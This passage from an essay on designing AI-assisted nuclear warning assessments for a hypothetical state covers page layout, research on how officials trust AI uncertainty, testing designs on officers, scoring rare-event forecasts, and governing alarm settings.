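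| Danger of each option, in expected deaths | Alert the bombers: 90,000, before counting any lives saved. Call State B's leader: 30,000. Strike now: 538,000, assuming a 5% chance that the strike starts a nuclear war. Take no action for 72 hours: 45,000. Wait for the second system, and strike only if it also raises an alarm: 33,000. |
| Legal facts | Intent: no evidence that distinguishes an attack from an exercise. Capability: nuclear missiles, readiness of crews unknown. Waiting: possible until about 08:00, when the launchers will have scattered. Alternatives to force: hotline call not tried. Civilian share of the 20,000 certain deaths from a strike: not yet estimated. |
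| Dissent | The missile desk prefers the 4.3% figure, because no exercise on record involved this many launchers. |
| Next review | 06:00, or at once if State B fires anything or recalls its launchers. Do not use this page after 06:00. |

The order of the fields is meant to protect a reader who stops early. The first two fields state what might happen and how likely it is. The third shows that much better evidence will be available in four hours, which the reader should know before seeing possible responses. The sources come next because they determine how far to trust the probability. The options follow all the evidence so that the death tolls are less likely to influence how the reader judges the probability. They are listed alphabetically so that their order doesn't suggest a preference. The legal facts come after the options because they limit which ones are open.

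Each field is meant to prevent a mistake that has already happened. Stating the event and time window prevents later arguments about whether a warning came true. The number and its range replace vague phrases like the "serious possibility" of 1951. A field on what would change the estimate discourages a leader from acting just before the evidence improves. The age of each source might have exposed the old record behind the Minab strike, and a note on whether sources were independent would have helped during the false alarm of November 1979. Showing the danger of every option keeps readers from assuming that force carries no risk of nuclear war. The legal field gives facts where a tool might otherwise print "imminent". A review time keeps people from relying on an estimate after its assumptions no longer hold, as happened with "a fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs.

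Dissent comes last on the page, so an official who shortens the page will cut it first. The software should block the release of any page that leaves the dissent field empty. If nobody disagrees, the field should list the offices that staff consulted. It may also be better to put dissent directly beneath the probability. No experiment has compared these two orders, so State A should test both.

### What officials were ready for

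The most direct evidence on how such a page should handle AI comes from a 2024 study by Hughes and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. Over seven months, they interviewed 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, some in focus groups, and then ran the exercise with 16 senior officials.

Many of those senior officials were not ready to use AI-derived intelligence for a major decision. They scrutinised it much more than they would other sources. They thought it useful for starting an investigation, but not enough on its own to justify high-stakes action. Their technical knowledge varied so widely that the experts led the discussion and others dropped out of parts of it. One participant, who admitted knowing very little about AI, said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." In a real crisis, that person might defer to whichever colleague sounded most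 technical.

Hughes and colleagues recommend a main assessment that anyone can understand, with an annex on the system's performance and limits available on request. They also suggest short, optional expert briefings immediately before high-stakes meetings, introductory training for officials, and formal accreditation of AI systems. State A could put the eight fields on the front page and put the base-rate calculation, false-alarm records and repeated model runs in the annex.

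Under one of their proposals, analysts would condense a model's technical measurements into two, accuracy and consistency over time, and then into a single rating of "statistical confidence". This needs care when the event is rare. State A's launcher alarm is right in about 98% of 72-hour windows because it stays silent in nearly all the quiet ones, yet 219 of 220 alarms are false. Software that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate. A rating based on overall accuracy would therefore make the alarm look far more trustworthy than it is, so the front page should show that only 1 in 220 alarms is real, whatever else goes into the annex.

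The participants generally thought most finished assessments need to mention only that AI was used. That seems too little when the AI's work supports the main judgement. The false report about the Chinese ship went as far as it did partly because nobody could see which step the chatbot had performed.

### Research on showing a model's uncertainty

*Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), from the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reviews research on how people respond when AI systems express uncertainty. Most of that research consists of experiments outside intelligence work. Dreslin and Baweja also designed interviews with analysts at four national laboratories, but had not yet conducted them.

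Several of its findings apply to State A's page. People benefit more from learning why a system is uncertain than from learning only that it is, which supports naming the base rate as the reason for the wide range. Users lost less trust in a system after it failed if it had disclosed its uncertainty. On complex and uncertain tasks, people relied on AI more but were worse at judging when to rely on it. Official certification made novices trust AI more, but could make experts trust it less if the certification looked like marketing. Accreditation of the kind Hughes and colleagues propose could therefore reassure the readers who are least able to question the tool.

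The review does not identify a best format. In a 2025 comparison of words and graphics for intelligence analysis, analysts responded slightly more to differences in the words than to differences in the graphics, but their judgements were inconsistent in every format. Dreslin and Baweja propose a controlled experiment to measure how different displays of uncertainty affect users' trust, reliance and accuracy.

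*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged wording made people less likely to accept an AI's answers but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding "may" and "possibly" throughout the page would probably do the same. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that citations can increase trust even when the cited material gives weak support, so a long list of sources could make a poorly supported estimate look well supported. It also notes that forcing people to think before they accept an AI's answer may reduce overreliance, though it takes more effort. State A could do this by asking officials to write down their own estimate before they open the page.

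### Test the page on officers

To test layout, staff should give two groups of officers the same facts in different arrangements. Comparing the bad page with the good one would be a poor test because the pages contain different information, and a reader who learns that a strike carries a 5% risk of nuclear war ought to support it less. To test whether a field is worth its space, staff should compare the page with a copy that lacks only that field.

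The evidence should vary too. Half the officers could see the 0.45% estimate after one alarm, and half the 17% estimate after two. Chance should decide which officer gets which version. Here is one set of invented results, showing the share of officers who support a strike:

| Layout | One alarm (0.45%) | Two alarms (17%) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before options | 10% | 45% |
| Options before evidence | 30% | 50% |

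Support for a strike rises with the evidence in both rows, as it should. But when the danger is small, putting the options first triples that support, although nothing about State B has changed. Staff would have good reason to reject that layout even if they disagreed about the right level of support.

Staff should measure at least three things:

- *Recalled probability.* About fifteen minutes after taking the page away, ask each officer for the chance of attack. Someone who remembers 0.45% as 4.5% is wrong by a factor of ten, so the errors should be recorded as ratios. Then have the officer brief a colleague who has not seen the page, and ask the colleague the same question, because real estimates pass through several people.
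- *Support for force.* Ask which option the officer would choose, with every option on the list, and how sure they are.
- *Requests for more information.* Let officers ask for the second system's report or the annex, at a cost in time. They should ask more often when waiting could change the answer.

Questionnaires about trust are not enough. Dreslin and Baweja cite evidence that people's reliance on AI changes with the task more than their stated trust does. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a drone-security study, recorded what operators decided before and after they saw the interface, and measured how often they kept a correct first judgement when the AI was wrong. State A can run a similar test by planting an error in some pages, such as marking two sources as independent when they share a satellite feed, and counting the officers who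 catch it.

Sixteen participants are too few for such a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 10% to 30%, staff need about 60 officers per version. To detect a rise from 10% to 20%, they need about 200 per version. Military colleges can supply that many officers. Friedman recruited officials for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* by making his survey part of their courses and giving each of them personal feedback, and in most classes more than 90% took part.

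An exercise also can't reproduce the fear of a real alarm, and people who know that researchers are watching may behave more carefully, as Hughes and colleagues warn. Staff can run some sessions at night with a two-minute limit. A layout that misleads rested officers in a classroom is unlikely to work better for tired officers at night.

### Check the people who make the estimates

A clear page can still contain a poor estimate. The officials in Friedman's survey were so overconfident that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.250 they would have received by answering 50% to every question.

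Two minutes of reading about overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274. That is a large improvement for so little training, but the trained officials still did worse on average than someone who answered 50% throughout. The officials were also giving quick answers in a survey. Researchers who examined 1,514 forecasts from real Canadian intelligence reports found the opposite fault, too little confidence. State A should therefore run the same kind of survey on its own analysts and compare the results with their published estimates, rather than use Friedman's figures to correct them. The survey took Friedman's team about twenty minutes per class to administer and score.

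### Why rare events resist scoring

Suppose State A's tool raises 300 alarms and no attack follows. If the true chance of attack per alarm were 1%, a run of 300 without one would happen only about 5% of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

The record is therefore strong evidence against any rate above about 1%, including the pessimistic 4.3%, but it provides little evidence about lower rates. The chance of seeing no attack would be about 26% if the true rate were 0.45%, and about 87% if it were 0.045%. Collecting the 300 alarms would take more than 120 years, even if State A and State B were in crisis the whole time.

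The Brier score helps little here because it squares the error. As *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows, it therefore penalises an error of a given size equally at every probability. A logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and it is much more sensitive to ratios. The table gives the average penalty for two mistakes.

| Mistake | Squared-error penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
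|---|---|---|
| Saying 0.045% when the true chance is 0.45% | 0.000016 | 0.0063 |
| Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% | 0.01 | 0.020 |

Squared error penalizes one slightly wrong answer about a coin flip as much as about 600 tenfold errors about the chance of an attack, while the logarithmic score penalizes it as much as three such errors.

Logarithmic scores also have a weakness, because they give an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong. To avoid this, designers often set a floor on the probability used in scoring. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training language models to forecast, shows that a floor of 0.1% removes the incentive to report very small probabilities honestly. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.045% then scores best by reporting zero, which a warning tool should never do. The floor must be far below the smallest probability that anyone cares about.

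*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and still rewards honest estimates. The paper uses it to compare methods of predicting how often small language models would produce a particular word, with chances between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Users can set how heavily the score penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When the penalty for underestimates was heavy, a method that tended to guess too high could beat a less biased one. State A should therefore weight the two errors equally when it chooses a tool for estimating probabilities, and account for the greater harm of a missed attack in its threshold for action. The score also requires the true probabilities, so it works only on test problems where these are known.

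### Find cases that can be scored

No scoring formula can make up for the lack of actual attacks, so staff need to score forecasts of other events. One option is to use events that could lead up to an attack. Tonight's assessment contains several forecasts that will resolve within days, such as whether the second system will raise an alarm, whether State B's leader will take a call, and whether the launchers will return to their garrisons.

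Breaking a rare event into steps makes each part easier to check. Suppose staff reach 1 in 10,000 by multiplying the chances of four steps, each with a 10% chance of following the one before. If one step could have happened in a hundred past cases, it would have happened in about ten of them, enough to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance. Nobody can check the last step, from readiness to an order to fire, in the same way, so the page shouldn't suggest that a good record on troop movements proves skill at predicting launches.

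Simulations can supply outcomes with known odds. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused simulated cities in an open-source version of the game SimCity and ran each one forward 1,000 times with different random events. The share of runs in which an outcome occurred gave its true probability. They asked 24 language models for forecasts, including 940 about outcomes with a true chance of 5% or less. Every model's average forecast for these was too high, ranging from 5% to 30% when the true average was 1.5%. More capable models overestimated by less.

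This is some of the best evidence so far on how language models handle small chances, and it suggests that raw estimates may be several times too high. However, the researchers picked these questions for their low true odds, so almost any imperfect forecaster would appear to overestimate them. They also mostly ran the models at the lowest available reasoning setting, and the size of the error depended on how they asked. In addition, 1,000 runs cannot reliably measure a chance of 1 in 10,000. State A could build its own crisis simulation and run it far more often, but the "true" odds would be the ones its designers built in.

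Past crises would make a bad alternative test. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that the date of a test can give away the answer. If a model is asked in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth lived to 100, the date shows that she did not, since she would have reached that age in 2026. Similarly, any model will have learned in training that no crisis since 1945 has ended in a nuclear attack, so it can score perfectly on all of them by answering zero.

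Staff can also feed the tool invented cases, some with signs of an attack and some without. A hundred simulated attacks would be enough to measure a 90% detection rate to within about six percentage points, and a thousand simulated quiet windows would be enough to measure a 2% false-alarm rate to within about one percentage point. These tests are only as realistic as the invented signals, and they don't measure the base rate. The tests must also run on a separate copy of the system. The false alarm of November 1979 began when test data reached NORAD's live computers.

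### Keep it working

These checks depend on records. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) propose that analysts enter each key judgement in a database when they submit a report, with its probability and deadline. The database would then prompt someone to record the outcome at the deadline. They replied to those who thought the job too large that four people, each checking one judgement a day, could have kept up with the roughly 25,000 judgements that a CIA official attributed to nearly twenty years of national estimates. They also want the database to show which possibilities analysts considered, so that later investigators can distinguish an event that analysts judged unlikely from one they never considered.

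For an AI tool, the log should also record the exact inputs and prompt, the model version, the alarm setting, the names of everyone who read the page, and what they did next. It should keep the page exactly as they saw it.

A software update can change an estimate while the world stays the same. Suppose State A's supplier replaces the language model overnight, and the same launcher evidence now gives 1.5% instead of 0.45%. A reader who compares the two pages will think the danger has tripled. Staff should run both versions on a fixed set of cases before switching, and print a notice on the first pages issued after the change. Older kinds of machine learning need regular checks even without an update. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of models got worse over time as the world became less like their training data.

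Engineers may recommend a different alarm setting, but an official who answers to the head of government should approve it, because every setting trades missed attacks against false alarms. The request should show the expected number of each before and after the change. Action thresholds need approval at the same level or higher, since they depend on how the government values different harms. No analyst or supplier should be able to change the alarm setting or the action thresholds alone. During a crisis, staff should keep the current setting and show its result beside the result under any proposed setting.

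The log can also show when people have stopped using the page properly. An officer who dismisses every alarm will be right more than 99.5% of the time, so being right is not evidence of proper use. A better sign is whether the officer still makes the easy checks, such as looking for the second system's report. The opposite failure is to order the same precautions after every alarm, whether the page shows 0.045% or 4.3%. Other warning signs are a dissent field that always reads "none" and an annex that nobody opens.

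### Will anyone read it in a crisis?

Leaders in a crisis are tired and short of time, and may hear the news by telephone. Some evidence supports the objection that only an analyst would want an eight-field table. For *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, Isaksen and McNaught interviewed ten senior Norwegian military decision-makers, most of them generals or admirals. Most interviewees preferred likelihood in words instead of numbers, and they wanted several alternatives only if time allowed.

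But all ten also wanted to know whether collecting more intelligence could change the decision, and so did the analysts in the study. That is the third field on State A's page. Several were dissatisfied with the usual military practice of presenting only the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. For State A, those would probably be an exercise and an attack, which would leave out the possibility that State B has moved its launchers out of fear.

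Staff can prepare for a reader with twenty seconds by writing a version to be spoken:

> There is about a 1 in 220 chance that State B will fire a nuclear missile at us in the next three days. A second system will report by six, and its report will probably lower that chance to near zero. Striking now is far more dangerous than waiting. Nobody has called State B's leader yet.

The spoken version uses "1 in 220" because a listener can miss a decimal point. Staff should test this version too, on officers who hear it once over a bad line. Leaders should see the full page in routine exercises so they know where to look in a crisis.

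If the warning is of missiles already in flight, there may be only minutes to decide, and even the spoken version may be too long. Earlier preparation helps in that case, such as deciding which independent sensors must confirm an attack before anyone wakes the head of government. The launcher alarm, by contrast, leaves four hours until the second report, which is enough time to spend twenty seconds on the assessment.
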